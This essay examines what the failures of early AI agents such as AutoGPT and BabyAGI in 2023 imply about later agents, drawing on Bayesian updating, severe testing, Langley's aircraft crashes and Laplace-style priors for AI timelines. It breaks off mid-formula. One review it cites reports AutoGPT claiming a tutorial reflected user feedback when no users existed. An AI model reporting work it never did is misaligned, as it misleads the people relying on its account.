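# How much the failures of early AI agents tell us about what later agents can do

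## The question, and the agents of 2023 that raised it

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Most agents of the 2020s are built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This ability lets it answer questions, draft letters and write computer code. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a language model. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. It can't open files or send emails, and after answering, it does nothing until someone types again.

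A chatbot asked to plan a child's birthday party will readily produce a list: pick a date, book a hall, invite the guests, order a cake. But somebody must then carry out the list and, if the hall is full on Saturday, move the party to Sunday and write again to the parents who had already accepted. An agent does this second part, in which each step depends on how the last one turned out. To do it, the model needs a program around it, which engineers call a scaffold. The scaffold supplies the prompts (the text the model receives), tools such as web search, a memory, and the loop that calls the model again after each action.

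Developers can therefore improve an agent by writing a better scaffold or by using a better model. Better models have come largely from scale, meaning the amount of computation and data used in training and the size of the model, and scale is very expensive. But a scaffold costs almost nothing. In 2023 anyone who could program a little could write one in a few days and pay OpenAI a few cents for each call to GPT-4. Fernando Borretti observed in *Thoughts on LLM Agents* (an LLM is a large language model) that this left agents to be built by people who couldn't change the model, while the people best qualified to build them were busy making models.

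### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer based in Edinburgh, published the code for AutoGPT online on 30 March 2023. A second program, BabyAGI, followed within days. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm who says he is not a software developer, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for start-ups and tried to automate the whole process. A friend named the result after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Neither project trained a model. By the count in Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* (2023), BabyAGI began with fewer than 150 lines of code, and AutoGPT had about 7,300.

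Dan Chen of the investment firm Sequoia Capital spent an afternoon reading the code of several such agents. AutoGPT ran a simple loop, which Chen described in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*. The user typed a goal, such as a birthday party for a daughter who likes unicorns. The scaffold sent GPT-4 a prompt containing the goal, a list of available commands (search the web, read or write a file, run some code) and as much of the record of earlier steps as would fit. GPT-4 returned a few lines of reasoning and one command to run next. The scaffold then called the model again to assess whether the proposed action was good or bad, and why. After that, the scaffold ran the command, stored the result, paused for the user's approval unless the user had waived it, and sent the next prompt. BabyAGI's loop was built around a task list. One call to the model carried out the top task, another added new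 tasks based on the result, and a third put the list in order.

Both programs needed an outside memory because the standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, at once. Text that no longer fit went into a store, and the scaffold could fetch the pieces that looked relevant.

People had high hopes for these agents. Richards's first demonstration was an AI that would set up and run businesses to increase its owner's net worth. On 1 April, in a Twitter post that Gizmodo reprinted, Richards announced that AutoGPT could now run its own code, which would allow it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". A Latent Space essay called agents the next "killer app" of AI, but judged them to be about as far along as self-driving cars were in 2015 and predicted that people would hand over control gradually during the following decade. Within weeks AutoGPT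 had more than 100,000 "stars", or marks of approval from programmers, on the code-sharing site GitHub. One commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated the future of AI, thought that lower costs and a better way of pruning useless actions would probably turn AutoGPT into full artificial general intelligence.

The results were poor, and most people who reported them described similar failures. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware (2023) asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for a fictional web-design company, and specified that the company collects no data about its users. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Piltch had three pages, including a privacy policy under which the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. In another session, AutoGPT worked on a Windows tutorial. Its output included a plan to try the text on a sample group of users and, about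 ten seconds later, a line reporting that the tutorial now reflected their feedback, although there were no users. Piltch also asked BabyAGI for five tutorials. It wrote the first on its list, changed the list, and started again at number one, and it would apparently have continued until the money ran out.

Cost was a real constraint. A reviewer for New Atlas, in *The insane promise* (2023), asked AutoGPT to collect five campfire songs with their chords. It did this fairly well, then started over and spent ten or more further steps browsing music websites without adding anything. The run made 94 requests to OpenAI and cost about 45 cents because the requests were short, but longer requests cost more. OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand of answer, so a 50-step plan that used the full 8,000 tokens at each step would cost $14.40, assuming four fifths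 of the tokens were prompt. Chatterjee's *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* collected complaints from users, some of whom had left the program running all night in a loop that produced nothing. Another had lost $10 and still expected the tool to be "amazing in a year or so".

Borretti sorted the failures into three patterns. Some agents kept returning to goals they had already visited. Some split a task into subtasks, one of which was in effect "do the work", then split that subtask the same way, without end. Others drifted from one vague goal to the next.

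The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On AutoGPT*, asked what the program had accomplished so far and answered: "Nothing, absolutely nothing". He then took some of it back, since a few people found it handy for market research, but he also pointed to a silence. A great many people were trying the program, and hardly anyone was showing off a result. That silence deserves more weight than any single review. None of the reviewers measured anything: each made a handful of runs on loosely worded tasks, and Piltch conceded that a human web designer would have come back with questions before starting. But with so many enthusiasts at work, a striking success would have been on Twitter within the hour. (One candidate did appear there, a chief executive whose agent had saved him $217.85. New Atlas suspected that his own company's software had done most of the work.)

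### The dispute of April 2023

So hardly anyone who had tried AutoGPT thought that it worked well. The disagreement was about what its failure meant.

One commenter on LessWrong argued that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to act as an agent, a crude wrapper would have been enough to show it. Such a wrapper existed and the ability had not appeared, so the commenter took the failure as evidence against the whole approach of making agents out of language models, not just against one hastily written program.

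The argument is valid, but it depends on the first premise, which some of the evidence supports. When the New Atlas reviewer gave the campfire-song task to ChatGPT with web access and no agent loop, it returned a list with links almost at once, but none of the links worked. In Chen's party-planning example, the model requested a file named "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist. Such inventions come from the model. A more careful scaffold can catch some of them, but a model that makes things up every few steps is poorly suited to a fifty-step task.

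Others on the forum answered that AutoGPT was a poor example to judge from, and the reviews contain plenty of evidence for this view too. The program could ask its user for permission but never for information, and it could not navigate ordinary web pages. Chen noted that when Twitter returned an error because nobody had logged in, an agent could not work out what to do next. Even the absurd privacy policy may have been partly the scaffold's fault. Piltch's log includes a plan to delegate the writing of the pages to a second agent, and the instruction about user data could have been lost in the handover. If a model fails because its scaffold left out information it needed, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability.

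Another answer was that a model trained to act as an agent would do far better. GPT-4 had learned to continue text and reply in conversation, not to work on one task for hours. Chen suggested further training on records of agents' runs, at least for a limited set of tasks, and thought that agents that truly worked would also need better models. Piltch expected the agents to improve as the models did.

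Mowshowitz had more faith in the scaffold. He expected "a number of large step-jumps in capability" as its parts improved, even without a better model. The loops looked easy to fix, and nobody had yet tried the obvious remedies for distraction. He also argued that these agents could build up to larger tasks. An agent of this type breaks a task into subtasks until each is small enough for the model to do directly. Once it can reliably do subtasks of a certain size, it can treat each as a single step, combine them into something larger, and repeat. This argument depends on the agent doing the subtasks reliably, which agents could not do in April 2023.

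The forecasts at the end of Mowshowitz's essay are more careful than its passage about step-jumps. He expected AutoGPT and its relatives to stay "severely limited" in the short term, and thought they could fairly be called "overhyped". For a while, the useful agents would be less general and less automatic, working through bounded tasks with a human checking. He expected economically important effects to begin roughly with a model at the level of a GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that model took long to arrive. A GPT-5 would make such systems much more robust. He apologised for the vague dates, since he could not tell whether to think in weeks, months or years.

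Seth Herd's *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) gave a reason from cognitive science to expect scaffolds to matter. Human abilities such as memory, planning and attention reinforce one another, so improving one part of a scaffold should make the other parts more useful. Work on scaffolds was also cheap enough for individuals and small firms to join in. Herd's caveat, which has held up well, was that this work might run into enough difficulties for the continued development of large models to eclipse it.

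Sarah Constantin, whose essay Mowshowitz discussed at length, was the most doubtful of the named participants. She thought an AI that could threaten humanity would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that stay fixed when its picture of the world changes. She believed nobody was close to building either, and did not expect such an AI in the 2020s and probably not in the 2030s. She considered AutoGPT a very weak version of it at best. Mowshowitz replied that years of tinkering by people across the internet would produce the fixed goals, that an understanding of causes would come with better models of the world, and that there were enormous profits to be made.

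### System, method and goal

By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

With that in view it is tempting to award the argument to the optimists and move on. But a forecaster can be right by luck and wrong after sound reasoning, and somebody who has to judge the failures of today's systems does not have the outcome to go by. The useful question is which of these people reasoned well on what they knew in April 2023. To answer it one has to know what each of them was making a claim about, and a failure like AutoGPT's can be evidence about three things:

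- the system, here the program that Richards released, running on GPT-4;
- the method, here the practice of putting a language model in a loop with tools and a memory;
- the goal, here an AI that carries out long tasks unaided, by whatever method, before a given date.

A failed run is direct evidence about the system, and a few dozen failures more or less settle whether that system can do the task. A failed run is weaker evidence about the method used to build the system, because a method succeeds if any system built with it succeeds, including those nobody has built yet. It is weaker still as evidence about whether the goal can be achieved, since another method may achieve it.

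Borretti, who found no agent that did anything impressive, listed five explanations and judged that the evidence fitted all of them. Agents made from language models might be impossible, like perpetual motion machines. The models might not be good enough yet, in which case the next generation would work. General-purpose designs might be doomed, so that developers should stick to narrow tasks. The designs might be too simple. Or the model might need to be trained as part of an agent, with the whole system learning together. The last three explanations count against only some versions of the method. None of the five rules out capable agents altogether, since even the first applies only to agents made from language models.

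The LessWrong sceptic made a claim about the method, and whether it was false depends on how broadly we define that method. The agents of 2026 still consist of a language model, a loop and some tools, but their makers also train the models for this kind of work, which nobody outside a large laboratory could do to GPT-4 in April 2023. The sceptic was wrong if the method includes any agent with a language model at its core, but may have been close to right if it means only an unmodified chatbot model in a home-made loop. Under the narrower definition, the people who expected large jumps from scaffolds alone are the ones who need to explain the results. Constantin's forecast was about a more distant goal than finishing a day's programming, so the success of coding agents does not refute it. The enthusiasts of the first weeks made the opposite mistake to the sceptic's. The system could not yet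 reliably handle a list of five songs, but they credited it with the promise they saw in the method.

AutoGPT's failure should have changed opinions of the method only a little, because such a program was very likely to fail even if the method was sound. Richards released it sixteen days after GPT-4 came out.

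## How one failed attempt changes a probability

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes probabilities, lets a forecaster say how little "only a little" is. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, and a claim with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1. After a failure,

new odds = old odds × P(failure if the claim is true) ÷ P(failure if the claim is false).

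The fraction we multiply the old odds by is called the likelihood ratio. If a failure is equally probable whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the failure counts against the claim.

Most arguments about failed attempts depend on the top of the fraction, the chance of failing even though the claim is true. One minus this chance is the power of the test, the chance that it shows success when the ability is there. A negative result is more informative from a powerful test, which seldom misses an ability, than from a weak one, which comes out negative nearly every time even when the ability is there.

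### Two claims, one failure

Take the claim that GPT-4 in a simple loop can run projects lasting several hours, and a forecaster who gave it 50% before anyone had tried AutoGPT. Suppose that if the claim is true, AutoGPT still fails with probability 0.2, through bad luck or a clumsy prompt. If the claim is false, it fails with probability 0.98, which leaves a little room for a fluke. (These numbers, like those in the later examples about AutoGPT, are illustrations. Nobody measured them.)

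If the claim is true in 100 of 200 such cases, AutoGPT fails in 20 of those 100 and in 98 of the 100 where the claim is false. Of the 118 failures, 20 come from cases where the claim is true, so one failure lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 17%.

AutoGPT's failure is weak evidence against the claim that some agent will do day-long software tasks by the end of 2026, because AutoGPT was likely to fail whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the probability of failure was 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.96, and a prior probability of 50% falls to about 49%.

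| | GPT-4 in a simple loop can run multi-hour projects | Some agent does day-long software tasks by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of failure if true | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Chance of failure if false | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Probability after a failure | 17% | 49% |
| Probability after a success | 98% | 83% |

The LessWrong sceptic's argument left no room for such differences. It held that if GPT-4 had the ability, a crude wrapper would have shown it, and since the wrapper showed nothing, GPT-4 lacked the ability. This form of argument, called modus tollens, is valid as long as the first premise holds without exception. If the wrapper would only probably have shown the ability, the conclusion no longer follows. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that modus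 tollens has no probabilistic counterpart, because a hypothesis can make an observation very improbable and still be probable itself. For example, any particular hand of thirteen cards has a chance of about 1 in 635 billion if the dealer shuffled fairly, but players who pick one up don't conclude that the dealer cheated.

Sober holds that evidence is always comparative, because what matters is whether a rival hypothesis makes the observation more probable. AutoGPT's failure favours "GPT-4 in a loop is not enough" over "GPT-4 in a loop is enough". It hardly favours "agents will do day-long tasks by 2036, but not before 2030" over "agents will do day-long tasks by 2026", since we would expect a poor showing in April 2023 under either. People who said the failure counted "against agents" had often not decided which of these comparisons they meant.

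### What a success would have meant

The last two rows of the table look lopsided. For the 2026 claim, a success would have added 33 percentage points, while the failure subtracts only one. A critic could accuse an optimist of choosing numbers so that failures barely lower the probability.

With the claim at 50%, the overall chance of success was halfway between 5% and 1%, or 3%. The forecaster therefore had a 3% chance of ending at 83% and a 97% chance of ending at 49%, and the weighted average of the two is 50%, the same as the starting estimate. This holds for any set of numbers. The economics site Econlib quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, as stating the rule that the probability before the evidence is the weighted average of the probabilities one would hold after each possible result. If the average were higher than 50%, the forecaster would have had reason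 to raise the estimate before the test.

Anyone who would have taken a success by AutoGPT as evidence that capable agents were near has to take its failure as evidence that they were not, though that evidence may be very weak. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong as a general rule. The same reasoning also limits what sceptics can claim, because someone who was certain that the program would fail learned nothing when it did and can't cite the failure as support.

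The two columns of the table can't describe the same person, because anyone who gives the first claim 50% expects AutoGPT to succeed with a probability of 0.41, while the second column uses 0.03. Suppose an enthusiast gave a 50% chance that GPT-4 in a loop could run long projects. If it could, the enthusiast was 95% sure that agents would be able to do day-long software tasks by the end of 2026, and if it couldn't, 45% sure, which gives a forecast of 70% before AutoGPT was tried. AutoGPT's failure lowers the probability of the first claim to 17% and the 2026 forecast to about 53%.

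So the same failure should have lowered this enthusiast's probability by 17 points and a more cautious forecaster's by one. That seems right to me both as arithmetic and as common sense, because people who expected AutoGPT to run a business had been wrong about something, unlike those who expected a mess.

### A thousand failures with one model

AutoGPT had a great many users, and nearly all of them failed. One failure multiplies the odds of the claim about 2026 by 0.96, which lowers its probability from 50% to 49%. If every failure had the same effect on the odds, a hundred would lower the probability to below 2%, and a few hundred would bring it close to zero.

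But this multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one failure does not make the next more likely. These failures were not independent, because every user called the same model through much the same program. If the first user failed because GPT-4 could not stay on task for more than a few dozen steps, the second would fail for the same reason, whether or not better agents were three years away. The second failure needs its own likelihood ratio, based on how likely the second user was to fail given that the first had. That probability might be 0.998 if the claim is true and 0.999 if it is false, which makes the ratio practically 1. Thousands of failures with one model are therefore only slightly stronger evidence about the 2026 claim than a single failure.

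Repeated failures have more effect on the claim about GPT-4 in a simple loop, but only up to a limit. Suppose that half of the 0.2 comes from bad luck in a single run and the other half from a defect in AutoGPT that spoils every run. More failed runs can rule out bad luck but not the defect, so the claim's probability falls from 17% towards 9% and no further, however many times AutoGPT is run. Lowering it further would take failures with a different scaffold or task. Failures spread over decades and many methods share fewer causes, so together they can lower a probability much more.

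Thousands of people tried AutoGPT on different goals, so the lack of reported successes on Twitter was good evidence about what it could do. But it is almost no evidence about what agents can do in 2026.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science at Virginia Tech, makes a similar demand without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Mayo (2004) argues that a test gives good grounds for thinking an error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected the error had it been present. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) split this into two conditions that a claim must meet to pass a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce a result that agreed with the claim less well if it were false.

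The sceptic's claim that GPT-4 in a simple loop can't run multi-hour projects agrees with AutoGPT's failure. On the illustrative numbers, if the claim were false, the attempt had a 0.8 chance of contradicting it, so this was a fairly severe test. The claim that no agent will do day-long software tasks by the end of 2026 also agrees with the failure, but the attempt had only a 0.05 chance of contradicting it if it were false. Mayo and Spanos quote Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern statistical testing, who wrote that where the chance of detecting something is slim, failing to detect it "cannot be reasonably considered as anything like a confirmation" that it is absent. His example of a radically different situation was a test with a power above 0.95.

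A numerical example in the same paper shows that one negative result can be weak evidence for one claim and strong evidence for another. A test uses 100 measurements, say of lead in blood, to check whether the true average is above 12 units, and raises an alarm only if the measured average exceeds 12.4. The measured average is 12.3, so there is no alarm. A "Ms Rosy" infers that the true average is at most 12.1. But if it were 12.1, the measured average would have exceeded 12.3 only 16% of the time, so the test had little chance of showing her wrong. The inference that the true average is at most 13 is far safer, because a true average of 13 would have produced a measured average above 12.3 with probability 0.9997.

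AutoGPT's failure was very good evidence that GPT-4 could not be trusted to run a company through that program, but poor evidence that GPT-4 could not act as an agent at all.

How badly an attempt fails matters too. In the blood example, readings of 12.39 and 12.1 both fail to trigger the alarm, but the claim that the true average is at most 12.2 passes with a severity of only 0.17 on the first reading and 0.69 on the second. A forecaster who records only "failed" loses this information. AutoGPT, for example, was far from being able to run a business, as it had trouble stopping after five campfire songs.

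Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, argues that a well-tested claim is not the same as a highly probable one. The distinction is useful even to people who assign probabilities to hypotheses. In April 2023, a forecaster might have had good reasons to think agents were unlikely to complete day-long tasks by 2026, such as the cost of training or the slow progress of earlier agents, but AutoGPT's failure added almost nothing to those reasons.

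### When the cause of the failure is known

Sober's 2009 essay on absence of evidence discusses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Somebody fishes in a lake with a net whose holes let anything shorter than ten inches escape, and every fish caught is more than ten inches long. The catch would have looked the same whether all the fish in the lake were that long or only half of them were, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the catch does not help us choose between the two hypotheses. It would seem to favour the first hypothesis if the angler did not know about the holes.

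Knowing why an attempt failed can have the same effect. An agent that meets a Twitter page on which nobody has logged in can't post, however well its model plans. Before we know about the login, the failed post counts a little against the model's planning. Once we know, the bare fact that it failed carries no information about planning, because a brilliant planner without a password would have failed as well. (It is still evidence that the agent could not work out what to do about the missing login.)

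Learning why an agent failed can also make the failure stronger evidence about its abilities. When GPT-4 asked for a nonexistent file of a daughter's preferences, the mistake was the model's own, so a forecaster who had blamed bad luck should have become more pessimistic about GPT-4 after learning the cause.

The people who explain why an agent failed are often the people who built it. They know it best, but they also have the most reason to blame something other than their own work.

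### Langley's aircraft

Samuel Langley, an astronomer and the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department to build an aircraft that could carry a person. On 7 October 1903, a catapult on a houseboat in the Potomac launched the aircraft with Charles Manly, Langley's engineer, aboard. It dropped into the river about fifty yards away. Two days later, the *New York Times* ran an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, which predicted that a working flying machine was one million to ten million years off. Langley tried again on 8 December, and the rear wings collapsed during the launch. On 10 December, a week before the Wright brothers flew, the newspaper advised Langley to stop wasting time and money on airships, as Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts.

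The editorial's mistake was in the forecast its writer already held, though people usually tell this as a story about reading too much into a failure. The editorial calls the crash "not unexpected", and by the rule of balance an expected failure should barely have changed the writer's forecast. The crash prompted the editorial, but the forecast came from a comparison with birds, which treated engineers as a slower kind of natural selection. If evolution needed a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight, and ten thousand for a bird that started with none, then mathematicians and mechanics working with passive matter might need one to ten million.

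The editorial also overlooked a success. In 1896 Langley's Aerodrome No. 5, an unpiloted, engine-driven model, flew for 90 seconds over some 3,300 feet and landed gently in the river, according to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. The *Times* argued that any flying machine other than a balloon probably needed a precision that mechanics could not reach, but Langley's model was such a machine and had already flown. Carrying and steering with a person aboard was a harder problem, though the model had shown that the whole enterprise was not hopeless. The Wrights drew the same conclusion. Tom Crouch, a Smithsonian curator quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, credits Langley's flying models with having "proved to them the thing could be done".

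Suppose that before Langley's first crash, an open-minded reader saw a 50% chance that somebody would make a powered, piloted flight within ten years. If nobody was going to succeed in that time, Langley was bound to fail. If somebody was, Langley might still fail with a probability of, say, 0.8, since there were other contenders and first trials go wrong. The crash should therefore have lowered the reader's forecast to 44%. The second crash should have lowered it very little further, because it involved much the same machine and catapult.

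Langley and Manly blamed the launch. Major Macomb, who watched both attempts for the War Department, agreed, and reported that the accidents had "prevented any test of the apparatus in free flight". If they were right, the crashes were another case of Eddington's net and gave no evidence even about whether this aircraft could fly. But Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel in 2004 and concluded that the structure could not bear the loads at launch. When mechanics refitted the aircraft in 1915 with a rear support like the original, the rear wings folded up again. The 1903 machine very likely could not have flown from any catapult, so the *Times*, which blamed the aircraft, was probably closer to the truth than Langley and Manly.

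So the crashes were probably good evidence against the system, and the builders' excuse was probably wrong. Neither point supports a forecast of a million years, because the Wrights were building a different machine. They learned little from Langley's crash that they had not already learned better from their own gliding. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1903), a letter of 16 October, Wright told Chanute, an engineer who had long encouraged the brothers, that Langley had "had his fling, and failed", and that it now seemed to be their turn to throw. He also reported a record glide of 43 seconds and said their new machine was far ahead of anything they had built before.

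A forecast close to zero also makes later news of success hard to believe. The astronomer Simon Newcomb published a sceptical article on flight on 22 October 1903, and *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how Americans received the Wrights' first reports, names such authorities as one reason why almost nobody believed the brothers had flown. Bayes' rule shows how even a careful reader can doubt a true report. Someone who gives powered flight one chance in a thousand, and then sees a report that is twenty times more likely to appear if the flight happened than if it didn't, should still put the chance at only about 2%.

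The Langley case is famous because the scoffers were proved wrong within ten weeks. Nobody reprints the editorials that mocked machines that never led to a working one, so we can't use this case to estimate how often scoffers are wrong. We can still use it to examine each step of the inference separately, knowing the answer.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

The 0.95 probability that AutoGPT would have failed if day-long agents were three years away is a judgement, and another forecaster might choose 0.9 or 0.99. A critic may fairly ask what we gain by applying a theorem to guesses.

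Some conclusions need very few guesses. If a success would have raised the probability of a claim, a failure must lower it, whatever the figures. The probability after a failure also can't be less than the probability before it multiplied by the chance of failing if the claim is true. Anyone who started at 50% and accepts that AutoGPT had at least a 90% chance of failing even with capable agents on the way can't end below 45%. This limit doesn't depend on the chance of failing if the claim is false.

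The calculation also shows where people disagreed in April 2023. The LessWrong sceptic might have put the chance that a model able to act as an agent would still fail at 0.05. If the chance of failure without that ability stays at 0.98, the failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 5%. The people who called AutoGPT a poor example might have put the first chance at 0.8, which lowers the probability only to 45%. The two sides could agree about every log and review and still differ this much, because they disagreed about how likely a capable model was to fail the test. Experimenters can investigate that, for instance by giving the same model a better scaffold and testing it again.

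Finally, the rule can be used in reverse to work out what someone must believe to reach a given conclusion. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that agents would be able to do day-long software tasks by the end of 2026, then lowered it to 17% because AutoGPT, a hobbyist's program from the spring of 2023, failed. Even if AutoGPT was certain to fail if such agents weren't coming by then, this person must believe it had about a four in five chance of working if they were.

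## What decades without success imply

AutoGPT's failures came within a few weeks and all involved the same model. But researchers have been trying to build machines that think as well as people since the 1950s, using many methods, and sceptics often argue from this longer record of failure that success in the next few years must be very unlikely. More than two hundred years ago, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that turns such a record into a probability.

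### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace imagined an observer who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how confident this observer should be that it will rise tomorrow. The sun has risen on 100% of past days, but after two or three sunrises it would be rash to feel certain. Laplace supposed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that beforehand every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

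chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes so far + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2).

The observer reasons as if they had seen one success and one failure before the first trial. After n failures and no successes, they therefore give the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can match people at no greater cost. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds research on AI risk.

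People usually date the field of AI from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. If each later year is a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance in 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance of failing every year until the end of 2036 was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by then. (Anyone who looks up the rule in Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, will find "+ 1" in the denominator of one formula. This is a misprint, and the calculations there use + 2.)

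Laplace's rule gives absurd results for 1956, even though its 20% chance of AGI by 2036 may look reasonable. Before the first trial, the rule puts the chance of success at 1/2, so the scientists at Dartmouth should have seen an even chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If they had counted in months, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. By 2020 the unit hardly matters, since counting in months also gives 20% for 2036, but that figure still partly reflects the high starting estimate. Under Laplace's rule, past failures are the only reason for doubt, but a sensible observer in 1956 would also have doubted success because ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

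The rule also implies that anything that has lasted some number of years has about an even chance of lasting as long again. Davidson applied this to a building that has stood for a month, which nobody would expect to come down a month later. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* objects that anyone estimating a building's life would use evidence from other buildings, and that the naive guess would be wrong but reasonable for somebody who had never seen one. That seems true, and it helps Davidson's case, because Laplace's rule is for people who have nothing to compare with, and a forecaster of AI can look at other ambitious research projects.

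### Davidson's generalisation

Davidson replaced Laplace's starting point with two numbers that the forecaster has to choose. The first-trial probability, p, is the chance of success on the first trial, as judged before anyone has tried. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to p. We can picture the forecaster as having already seen v successes in v/p imaginary trials. After n real failures there are still v successes, but now in v/p + n trials, so

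chance that the next trial succeeds = v ÷ (v/p + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2 and v is 1.

If a forecaster starts with p = 1/100 and then sees 100 failures, the chance for the next trial falls to 1/200 when v is 1, 1/110 when v is 10, and 1/1100 when v is 0.1. Even if we knew that the chance was exactly 1/100, we would see a hundred failures in a row about 37% of the time, so the run is only mildly surprising, and halving the estimate, as v = 1 does, seems fair. A v of 10 would suit someone who has watched many similar projects and knows how hard they are, and a v of 0.1 would suit someone who thinks the task must be either very easy or very hard. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1, which adds 1 to the denominator for each failure.

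A run of failures therefore has much less effect on someone who expected it. Suppose a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar country and has ten dry days. If the traveller's first estimate of the daily chance of rain was 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12, but if it was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60. The table shows the same effect for AGI, with one virtual success and each year treated as a trial.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within 16 years, as judged in 1956 | Chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036, after 64 failures |
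|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure refute the optimistic prior in Laplace's rule, but they lower the forecast of someone who started at 1/300 by less than one percentage point. For someone who gives AGI a 1.5% chance by 2036, the forecast would have been 1.6% without the long record of failure, so that record explains very little of why the figure is low.

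So nearly everything depends on p, which Davidson tried to estimate from comparable efforts. Research fields sometimes reach very ambitious goals within decades. In 1930 physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. He argued from such cases for giving AGI at least a 5% chance within fifty years of effort, which requires a p of at least about 1/1000. But technologies that transform all work are rare. Davidson counted two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and took their rarity as a reason to keep p below 1/100, even after allowing for faster progress in modern times. His least relevant comparison was with notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had resolved about 1 in 170 a year. He settled on a p of 1/300.

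(Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful introduction to the method, gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That is in fact his forecast for 2036 with calendar years as trials. A first-trial probability of 4% would have made the forecast 15%.)

### When to start counting

Unlike Laplace's observer, who counts every day there has been, a forecaster of AI has to choose a year from which to start counting failures. Davidson calls this the regime start-time, the time before which failures are very weak evidence about the chance of later success. He mostly used 1956, but one could also start in 1945, with the first digital computer, or around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. Another option is 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain may have.

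With p at 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% if the count of years without success starts in 2000, 8.9% if it starts in 1956, and 3.3% if it starts in 1650. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work, lowers the chance to 0.22%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 counted as 139 trials and the forecast rose to 5%.

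The start date matters just as much for agents. Programmers were writing agents decades before large language models existed, and none of those agents could do a day of a programmer's work. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2022 wanted to estimate the chance that agents would do day-long software tasks by the end of 2026, and chose a p of 1/20 and one virtual success (again, only as an illustration). Counting from 1956 gives 66 failures and a forecast of 4.5%, while counting from the beginning of 2020, the year of GPT-3, gives three failures and a forecast of 15%.

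Davidson's definition puts the older attempts in the same regime if whatever made them fail was still an obstacle later. The older programs could not understand ordinary written requests across a wide range of subjects, but language models largely could. Failures with that cause are almost no evidence about agents built on language models. But AutoGPT still lost track of long tasks and built on its own mistakes, so part of the old difficulty remained. It seems better to discount the earlier years than to count them fully or ignore them. If each year before 2020 counts as a tenth of a trial, the forecast is 12%.

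Counting failures only from a recent date also suits enthusiasts, who can restart the count whenever a new method appears and so never have to explain any failures. Anyone who restarts the count should therefore be able to name the obstacle that the new method removes.

### What counts as a trial

A calendar year is a crude unit because it counts the same whether ten people work on a problem or ten thousand do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial in two other ways, as a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI and as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to train an AI system.

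He chose percentages because we don't know even roughly how much effort AGI needs, and because ideas tend to get harder to find. His argument starts from a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ,

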